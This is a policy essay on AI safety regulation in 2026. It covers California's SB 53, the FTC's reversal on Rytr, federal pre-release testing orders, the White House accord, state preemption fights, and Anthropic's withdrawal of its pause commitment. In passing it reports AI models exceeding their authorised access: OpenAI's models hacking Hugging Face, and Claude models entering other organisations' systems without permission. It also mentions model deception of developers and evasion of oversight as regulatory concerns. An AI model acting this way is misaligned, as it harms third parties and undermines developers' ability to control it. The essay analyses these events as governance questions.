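Under California's SB 53, a large developer may release a model that its own tests show to be dangerous, if its framework permits this and it reports the results honestly. It does not need a shutdown system or an independent auditor, and it may set its threshold for danger so high that no model ever reaches it. Someone harmed by the model might still sue the developer for negligence, because SB 53 leaves duties under other laws intact.

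Colorado's change in wording may reduce testing. The old Act required developers to disclose limitations that were known or reasonably foreseeable, while the new one covers only known limitations. A developer that runs fewer tests will know of fewer problems and have less to disclose. California largely avoids this difficulty, because a large developer must describe how it assesses catastrophic risk and then follow the process it described.

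The size of California's penalty creates another gap. Suppose a large developer promises the $2 million safeguard in its framework and then leaves it out. Even if the state were certain to find out, one violation would cost the company at most $1 million. Lying about having the safeguard would be a second violation, but two maximum fines would only equal the money saved. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company subject to it, so if SB 53 makes these companies more careful, it will mostly be for reasons other than the fines.

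### Promises that the state can enforce

One of those reasons is that the law makes a company's promises more credible. Before 2026, a developer could promise a test, skip it, and face little more than criticism unless someone could prove deception under general consumer law. Now skipping the test is itself a violation. This helps the two competing firms, each of which was willing to take care if it could trust the other to do the same, because a published framework that the state can enforce is better evidence of what a rival will do than a press release.

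The ban on false statements may also make a company's reputation matter more. A developer that lies about its safety tests gives investors and business customers reason to doubt its other statements, as did the companies in Karpoff and colleagues' research that misstated their finances. Nobody has yet measured whether investors and customers would punish such a lie as severely as they punish false financial statements.

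The law would also have required disclosure of a change like Uber's removal of the second person from its test cars. If an AI developer's framework promised two independent reviewers, the company would have to publish and justify a decision to use only one. However, it would have 30 days after the change to do so. A developer could weaken its framework, release a model the next week and publish the revised framework afterwards, although its report on the model would have to appear by the release date.

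When promises are enforceable, a company that makes more of them has more it can be penalized for breaking. Promising to test "as appropriate" is therefore safer for the company than promising to test for a fixed number of weeks. If companies respond by writing vaguer frameworks, the law could make their statements more truthful but less useful.

### The first year under SB 53

A dispute over vague wording arose within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with a high cybersecurity risk. The group said this model had reached that level and that OpenAI did not appear to have added the safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company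 conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods.

The accusation was possible only because OpenAI had published its framework and a report on the model, which suggests that disclosure helps outsiders check a company's behaviour. But OpenAI had also written the rule it was accused of breaking, and was now explaining what it meant. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible breach embarrassing because the law asks companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", according to Fortune. A spokesperson for the Attorney General told the magazine that the office was committed to enforcing state law.

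A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily, but SB 53 did not require it to, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This is partly because the law generally counts an attack that injures nobody as a critical safety incident only if it does more than $1 billion of damage, or if the model deceived its own developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. SB 1047's wider definition might well have covered the attack, because it included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that made critical harm more likely.

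Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener considers the gap a mistake. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, called in August for California to strengthen it. One expert told Fortune (2026) that doing so might also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

California then turned to its general powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*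 (2026) reports that the suit also calls OpenAI a public nuisance. Public nuisance is an old legal ground for suing someone whose conduct endangers the community, and the state could use it without relying on SB 53.

No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If the state wins, developers will learn that careless testing can be unlawful even though no AI statute requires care. But they will learn it long after the attack, and only about conduct similar to OpenAI's.

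It is harder to tell whether SB 53 has made companies more careful. The legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the existence of those frameworks in 2026 is weak evidence of the law's effect. Better evidence would be a company adding a safeguard or delaying a release because it feared breaking its own published rules.

### The case for starting with disclosure

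The best defence of disclosure is that it produces the knowledge needed to apply a duty of care. A court applying such a duty has to decide which tests a sensible developer would have run, which is difficult if developers keep their methods secret. SB 1047 itself would have involved comparing one company's protocol with those of others. Judges and legislators can now make that comparison using published frameworks, and a victim who sues for negligence can ask why a company did less than its competitors.

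Disclosure is also an inexpensive way to start when nobody is sure what works. Requiring the wrong test would waste money and might lead companies to neglect a better one, which could be easier to identify if the law instead made companies explain the tests they use. Disclosure is unlikely to backfire in the way Laufer and colleagues describe, because SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety that a developer could leave someone else to meet.

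The political record also supports starting small. Newsom vetoed a duty of care, Hochul had New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases removed, and Colorado repealed its duty before anyone had to comply with it. Meanwhile, SB 53 has protected whistleblowers and made frameworks binding since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Cuéllar helped write, argues that how California implements the law will also affect how other governments regulate AI.

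This defence works only if someone acts on what the companies disclose. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers, but the department is not required to consider whether those developers should have a duty of care. The Office of Emergency Services must also begin publishing an annual summary of critical safety incidents. The first summary may leave out the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had no duty to report it.

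## United States federal policy since 2025

Congress has never passed a general law on AI safety. Federal policy toward developers has come mostly from executive orders and from agencies applying older laws, and both are easy to loosen. A president can revoke an order in a day, and an agency can cancel a settlement by a vote of its members. Donald Trump's administration has done both since January 2025, while trying to stop the states from regulating AI themselves. In 2026 it partly reversed course and began asking developers to let the government examine their strongest models before release.

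### The Rytr settlement

Rytr sells subscriptions to an online AI writing tool, which had a feature that wrote customer reviews. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, accused the company of violating Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials, or advertised for that purpose. The Commission approved the settlement that December over the dissents of two members, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak.

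In January 2025 Trump took office and Ferguson became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the FTC was to review all its final orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr by a vote of 2–0, according to its announcement, and gave its reasons in the *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. Rytr consented, so nobody in the proceeding argued for keeping the ban.

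One of the 2024 complaint's two legal theories was that Rytr supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. Courts have long held that a company violates Section 5 if it gives others the means to mislead the public. The Commission listed three situations in which this theory applies and decided that Rytr fitted none of them. The last column of the table is an inference about what each situation gives a toolmaker reason to check.

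| When a supplier is liable | Why the Commission cleared Rytr | What a toolmaker has reason to check |
|---|---|---|
| It gives sellers deceptive marketing material | Rytr supplied a tool, and only its customers might have made deceptive text with it | Its own templates and sample text |
| Its product is inherently deceptive | A customer can honestly use the tool to draft a review and then edit it | Whether the product has an honest use |
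| It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law | The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any illegal use, or that anyone had published the reviews | Clear warnings about particular customers, but not customers' behaviour in general |

The other theory was unfairness. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The 2024 complaint alleged that the review feature had little or no legitimate use. The Commission replied that the complaint offered no evidence of this, did not show that injury was likely, and itself described an honest use. Finding no violation, it concluded that the ban protected nobody and only burdened a young industry. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the theory against Rytr would also condemn the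 makers of pencils, printers and billboards.

The comparison with a pencil maker is weak because a pencil maker doesn't compose what its customers write or keep a copy of it. Rytr's software wrote the reviews, and its records showed that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of them, though hardly anyone has honest opinions about a thousand products. Rytr was also much better placed than the victims to notice a problem. If a thousand fake reviews each led ten people to waste $20, the total loss would be $200,000, but no shopper would sue over $20, and few would learn that the review was fake. The ban was also narrow, since Rytr could still sell a tool for other kinds of writing.

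But the Commission's 2024 complaint never alleged that any generated review had reached the public. The Commission could have looked for published ones before it acted. If it had found some and traced them to the heaviest users, the case for the ban would have been much stronger, and the later majority would have had to weigh actual harm against the burden on Rytr.

The rule about knowledge matters most for precaution. A company that studies its heaviest users may discover fraud and then have to act or risk liability, so it may be legally safer not to look and to rely on the Rytr decision. A supplier that ignores obvious signs should still be liable under the "reason to know" standard, but the Commission did not treat thousands of reviews as a sufficient sign. Colorado's new law has a similar flaw because it requires developers to disclose only the limitations they know about. A cautious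 toolmaker might keep checking anyway, because a future majority could return to the Commission's 2024 view.

The Federal Trade Commission promised to keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. Its example was DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", though the order in that case dates from three days before Trump took office. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that the Commission's AI initiatives before mid-2026 were mostly about allegedly deceptive claims of this kind.

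Such cases protect the people who buy AI products. Rytr's customers apparently got what they paid for, and the people at risk were shoppers who had never dealt with the company. The Commission therefore withdrew from policing the kind of harm that a developer has the least commercial reason to prevent. When it announced the Rytr decision, it did not name any other settlement it was reopening, but the Action Plan's instruction covers all its settlements, so any company under a similar order has reason to ask for the same treatment.

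### From required reports to voluntary tests

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training the largest models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it in January 2025 (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Its replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", commissioned the AI Action Plan and placed no safety duty on developers.

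The old duty was modest, since companies did not need the government's approval to release a model. Its main value was that it applied to every company above the threshold, including any that would not have volunteered. After the revocation, the government depended on agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing office in the Commerce Department. CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but nobody in the companies or the government is legally required to act on its findings.

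The administration became more interested in testing after Anthropic built Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software security flaws. The company considered it too dangerous to release publicly. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes the White House preparing to become a gatekeeper for such models, 15 months after Trump set out to free AI from government constraints. In early May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported.

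Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but cancelled the signing that day. He said he did not want to get "in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). A draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed a version with a limit of 30 days.

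### Thirty days with a model

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs security agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

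The 30 days in the order are the period before a model's release to trusted partners, so the government could see a model well before the public does. News reports often describe them instead as the period before public release.

A hospital or bank that repairs its software before criminals get a powerful new model will suffer less harm, even if the developer has taken no extra care. This is probably the most useful part of the arrangement. But the arrangement could also make developers less careful if they expect the NSA to find dangers they would otherwise have looked for themselves. The developer in Laufer and colleagues' analysis did much the same when it could leave safety work to the deployer. The order reduces this risk by testing only for cyber abilities, so it gives developers no help with other dangers, such as biological weapons.

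The order does not specify what happens if the government finds a model too dangerous to release. Section 3(c) bars reading the order as authority for a mandatory licence or approval, so officials can warn a developer or ask it to wait, but the order gives them no power to block the release. If the government's review overlaps with the company's own tests, taking part is a small burden. If the review delays the launch, even a month can matter to a company racing a rival, and each company then has the same reason to skip the review as the two competing firms had to skip the safeguard.

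Developers may still hesitate to refuse, because the government has other powers. In June it imposed export controls on Anthropic by letter. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) quotes a senior official who praised the commerce secretary's handling of the matter, and AInauten's summary of the article, published under the same title, identifies the Commerce Department as the one that acted. Such controls can limit who may use a model abroad, so they can harm a developer far more than a month's delay would.

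Developers now face a possible penalty (*F* in the earlier formula) that could be very large, but there is no public standard for how to avoid it. The threat may lead them to cooperate with the government without taking more care. If the government sometimes penalized a careful company for reasons unrelated to safety, companies would have less reason to be careful, as Polinsky and Shavell's analysis of mistaken penalties implies.

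The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises companies whose agents work with outside systems to check that the agents cannot exceed their authorized access. But federal hacking law generally requires intent, so it applies more easily to someone who uses AI to break in deliberately than to a developer whose model escaped from a careless test.

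### An unpublished framework

On 3 August an official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day the White House discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Nolan (2026) reported that those present agreed to it, but the administration does not plan to publish it.

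According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. The models must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. People briefed on the meetings said the framework did not clearly define "state of the art".

A review before release is worth more for an open model than for a closed one of the same capability, because nobody can reverse an open release. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model after launch can change or withdraw it. Leaving out open models still makes some sense, because the most capable American models are closed and the best open ones come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to volunteer.

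Classifying the test keeps developers from training models to pass it, and publishing the exact abilities that worry the NSA might help attackers. Neither reason justifies classifying the rules for taking part. Semafor reported industry concern that companies the White House had not briefed might stay out because they knew too little about the arrangement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that "secret, voluntary rules" could not govern so important a technology (Fortune (2026)).

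Supporters of light regulation raised the same objection. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration seemed to be creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. If the government and the large developers together choose which partners get early access, the companies that helped shape the framework could gain a head start over smaller companies that never saw it.

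Secrecy also weakens the pressure that usually makes voluntary arrangements work, because customers and investors cannot reward a company for following rules they cannot read. Ropes & Gray observe that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become standards of care in practice, and that companies that stay out face informal pressure as a result. A court might treat a failure to take part as evidence of negligence, but with the rules secret, a victim would have trouble proving what a careful company should have done.

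### The testing centre's independence

The June order gave CAISI no role of its own, even though it was already testing models. CAISI was told to take down its announcement of new testing agreements soon after it appeared, according to a source quoted in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials then told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order.

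The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which the order made responsible for the classified test along with the NSA and the Treasury, has lost much of its capacity. The administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). By then CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that this had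 raised concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

Closer ties to the White House could give the centre more influence, because Transformer found that its evaluations had seemed to have little effect on what the government did. An official who can call the president's staff may be able to get a dangerous release delayed. But the same staff want American companies to win the AI race, and some of them have feuded with Anthropic. If they could soften findings about companies they favoured or make findings about companies they disliked harsher, developers would have less reason to spend money on passing the tests and more reason to spend it on good relations with the White House. The Associated Press did not report that anyone had altered a result, but outsiders would find it hard to know if someone had while the centre's reports are on hold.

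Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wants oversight of frontier AI placed in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reported. A civilian agency still answers to the president, but it could publish its methods and results more easily than an intelligence agency.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that it asks of companies which train and deploy frontier models:

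- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them

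On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term does not change what developers must do, though the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents it as the start of a new era.

The accord responds to real failures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report, published the same day, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, a board committee that heard directly from the safety team might have acted on the warnings. The accord also calls for an outside audit, which California's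 SB 53 does not require.

But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text leaves open whether the measures will later become law.

With only six signatories, each can watch the others, and a well-publicized promise is harder to abandon than a private one. This pressure may be enough to secure precautions that cost little, such as setting up a board committee. It is less likely to secure expensive ones, such as delaying a launch after a bad audit, because a company that shortened the audit would reach the market first. The public would struggle to tell a thorough audit from a quick one.

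Existing law could make parts of the accord enforceable indirectly. If a large developer wrote the outside audit into the safety framework that California requires it to publish, the state could fine it for skipping the audit. The FTC could treat a false claim that an audit took place as deception, and it still promises to bring deception cases. The strength of the federal accord therefore depends partly on whether state laws survive, and the administration has been trying to override some of them.

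### Orders and agencies against state law

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order asked officials to draft a federal law that would preempt, or override, state ones (Steptoe).

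A president cannot cancel a state law by order, but Congress can override one, and a court can hold that an existing federal law already does so, for example because a company could not obey both. In July 2026 the FTC made such an argument in a proposed policy statement that the December order had required. Under the proposal, the Commission would use Section 5 against companies that secretly steer an AI system's answers toward goals its users did not choose (Arnold & Porter (2026)). The FTC (2026) cited Colorado's AI Act as a law that seemed to force developers to alter their models' output, and argued that federal law "impliedly preempted" such a law wherever the two conflicted.

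If the deception lies in hiding the change, a developer could obey both laws by disclosing it. Steptoe notes that the statement leaves open when disclosure would change what consumers expect. The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects that the Commission cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced.

The FTC's reasoning could apply to a state rule against discrimination, which may affect a model's answers about people. But it has little to do with the frontier safety laws in California and New York, because publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident doesn't change a model's output. Even if courts accepted the argument, it probably wouldn't affect most of California's SB 53.

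The threat of a lawsuit or the loss of federal money can lead a state to soften its law even without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act while the Justice Department was backing xAI's lawsuit, but the governor had wanted changes since 2024, so federal pressure was at most one of the causes.

### Federal duties in exchange for preemption

In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, published a 269-page draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. In return, large frontier developers would take on federal duties, including audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that they would have to publish frameworks covering catastrophic risk, the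 security of model weights, and the risk that a model they use internally might evade oversight. These duties resemble California's, and a document from Trahan's office describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

The penalties would be far larger than California's, at up to $1 million a day. A developer that promised the $2 million safeguard from the earlier example and left it out for a year would save twice California's maximum fine for that violation. The maximum federal fine for that year would be $365 million. Even with a 1% chance of detection, the expected fine would be $3.65 million, more than the cost of the safeguard. A single national law with penalties that large could produce more precaution than several state laws with small ones.

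Critics of the draft worried more about the limits it would place on states. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said it would turn today's minimum standards into a federal maximum. The Hugging Face attack later that summer illustrated the concern, because SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. Under the draft, California might have had to wait up to three years, or for Congress to act, to close that gap.

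A single law would save developers some money, but not much in this field, because New York's law is so close to California's that a company can use one framework in both states. The saving would grow if more states adopted different laws, for instance ones requiring different tests of the same model.

Trahan and Obernolte have since introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing new obligations on developers only in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The state frontier laws mainly cover these areas, so the bill could still freeze them. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. California could then require faster or fuller incident reports, and the federal law would set a minimum in states without rules.

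This version leaves open the difficult question of who decides which law is more protective. If a state required faster but less detailed reports, a developer could argue in court that the federal rule was stricter overall. Congress could avoid much of that litigation by comparing individual duties instead of whole laws.

Democrats won the House in the November elections and will control it from January 2027, which makes a law that simply overrides state rules less likely. Trump would still have to sign any bill, and his administration asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Until Congress passes a law, the state frontier laws remain in place, and a developer that declines the federal review or breaks the September accord does not violate any federal AI law.

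## Anthropic's withdrawal of its commitment to pause

Federal law places few safety duties on frontier developers, so much depends on their voluntary promises. Anthropic made the best-known one in September 2023, when it became the first company to publish a safety framework for frontier models. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to stop training or releasing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026 and gave "an anti-regulatory political climate" as one of its reasons. Developers rarely say publicly that politics has affected their safety policies, though Anthropic was also defending an unpopular decision.

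### The original promise

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, for example in helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what safeguards models that powerful would need.

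The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the change, quotes the 2023 wording in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic committed "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the next level. The last version before the rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), still described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

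The commitment to pause had an exception that grew over time, as Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did, it would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

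Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce its promise to pause, so the promise depended on how much breaking it would hurt the company's reputation. If a pause would cost $500 million in lost business and a broken promise would cost $1 billion in lost trust, the company would pause. But if its business then grew until the same pause would cost $10 billion, it would do better to break the promise, unless the value of its reputation had grown as quickly. A voluntary promise like this can therefore weaken as the models become more valuable and, likely, more dangerous.

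The old policy did lead to some precautions. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better classifiers, programs that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version, and the idea later influenced laws such as California's SB 53.

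### What version 3.0 dropped and added

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Several of the most demanding safeguards moved into the second group. The table is based mainly on Williams and Freund's comparison.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind capabilities | Pause, subject to the exception for rivals | No commitment to pause |
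| Protection against theft by hostile states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Planning ahead | Safeguards for two levels beyond current models | Safeguards for the next level only |
| Models that could automate AI research | Make a case that risks are acceptable | Pursue goals in a published roadmap |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
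| Overall risk assessment | No regular report | Report every three to six months |

The roadmap lists nonbinding safety goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable, and the company grades its own progress. The new Risk Reports go further than its earlier reports on individual models by estimating the overall risk and explaining why the company decided to proceed. They also cover models that the company uses only internally, if those pose significant extra risk.

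Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if Anthropic has removed significant parts of the public version and the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar. The company also promises to make a serious effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

Williams and Freund disliked the update at first, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted intense scrutiny, and a report that admits the risk is too high but defends the release anyway would probably attract less. They came to see the update more favourably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and partly because they valued the extra disclosure.

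### Revisions and early results

Anthropic (2026) lists the later changes on its policy page. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. Version 3.2, later that month, let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. None of these listed changes restored a duty to pause. The page showed version 3.4, in force since July, as the current version in December.

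The roadmap has produced at least one measurable result. Anthropic aimed to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal with an automated system in October 2026, almost three months early. This is a good sign, but the evidence comes from Anthropic's own report.

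Outside review has revealed more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish that disagreement. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. Competition therefore limited the company's new transparency, as it had limited the earlier commitment to pause.

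### Ambiguous tests

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: tests for dangerous abilities had produced ambiguous results, the political climate was against regulation, and no company could achieve the strictest safeguards alone.

Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time a trial ends.

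Anthropic would cross its threshold for AI research if AI doubled the pace of AI progress compared with 2018 to 2024. The company's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an implied factor of 1.97 from the private version. Even so, most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

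Uncertainty alone would not justify dropping the pause, however. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model needed ASL-3 safeguards, it applied them as a precaution. It could have written the same approach into the rules for higher levels, but it didn't, because stricter safeguards or a pause would have been much more burdensome than ASL-3. Williams and Freund note that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force it to stop.

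Anthropic may have become more honest about whether it has met its capability thresholds because meeting them now triggers lighter requirements. On 10 November 2026 it told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI research, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner reports that the policy now calls for measures such as detailed records of AI development and better security research. The old policy would have required protection against theft by states for a model with the corresponding ability, which would have given Anthropic much more reason to dispute the finding.

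### Safeguards that no company can achieve alone

The third reason explains why the company acted before its models reached the higher levels. Anthropic quotes a report by the research organization RAND saying that the strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If its models had reached a level that required such protection, the company might have had to stop for years.

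Anthropic's promise to pause was written for exactly this situation, in which it could not build the necessary safeguards alone. It could still have stopped training, but it had changed its mind about whether pausing would do any good.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the reason more directly in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes. He said that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He was describing the position of the careful firm in the earlier example, which loses business by installing a safeguard that its rival skips. Anthropic also argues on safety grounds that a company that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence the rest of the industry.

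That argument may be right, but a developer that believes the world is safer with it in the lead can use the same reasoning against almost any burdensome precaution. The argument is also hard to test, because nobody can observe how the industry would have behaved if Anthropic had paused.

### How much the political climate explains

Government policy matters mainly because it determines whether rivals must take the same precautions. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would prompt governments and other companies to act. A pause would then have put it at a disadvantage only until its rivals had to stop too. With no prospect of a rule requiring them to, the company expected the disadvantage to last as long as the pause.

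No government had required developers to pause, so there was no such duty to repeal. Even the federal order that Trump revoked had required only reports. If politics influenced Anthropic, it did so by making future rules look less likely. If developers have been preparing for stricter rules, a government can therefore weaken their precautions before it changes any of their existing duties.

Critics reply that Anthropic helped to create the climate it complained about. Mowshowitz argues that its leaders rarely called for strong measures, then used the lack of them to justify the change. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have campaigned for it more actively, although they accept that politics made this difficult.

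The company had also encouraged people to see the promise as firmer than it was. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, conceded that many employees had presented the early commitments as much more "ironclad" than they turned out to be, and called this poor judgement. Kaplan denied that the company was making a U-turn.

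Habryka nonetheless thinks Anthropic was right to abandon a policy it could not follow, and that it should still answer for breaking its word. This is a reasonable position. Announcing the change was more honest than quietly ignoring the policy later, but it also showed other developers, customers and legislators that a company can withdraw a safety promise when keeping it becomes too burdensome. They will therefore have less reason to trust future promises, including those of companies that mean to keep them.

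### Whether a binding rule would have saved it

If the law had required every frontier developer to meet the same standards, Anthropic's main reason for dropping its commitment to pause would have been much weaker. It could have paused without giving its American rivals an advantage, because they would also have had to pause once their models reached the same level. Its own promise would have mattered less, since the law would have required most of the same precautions.

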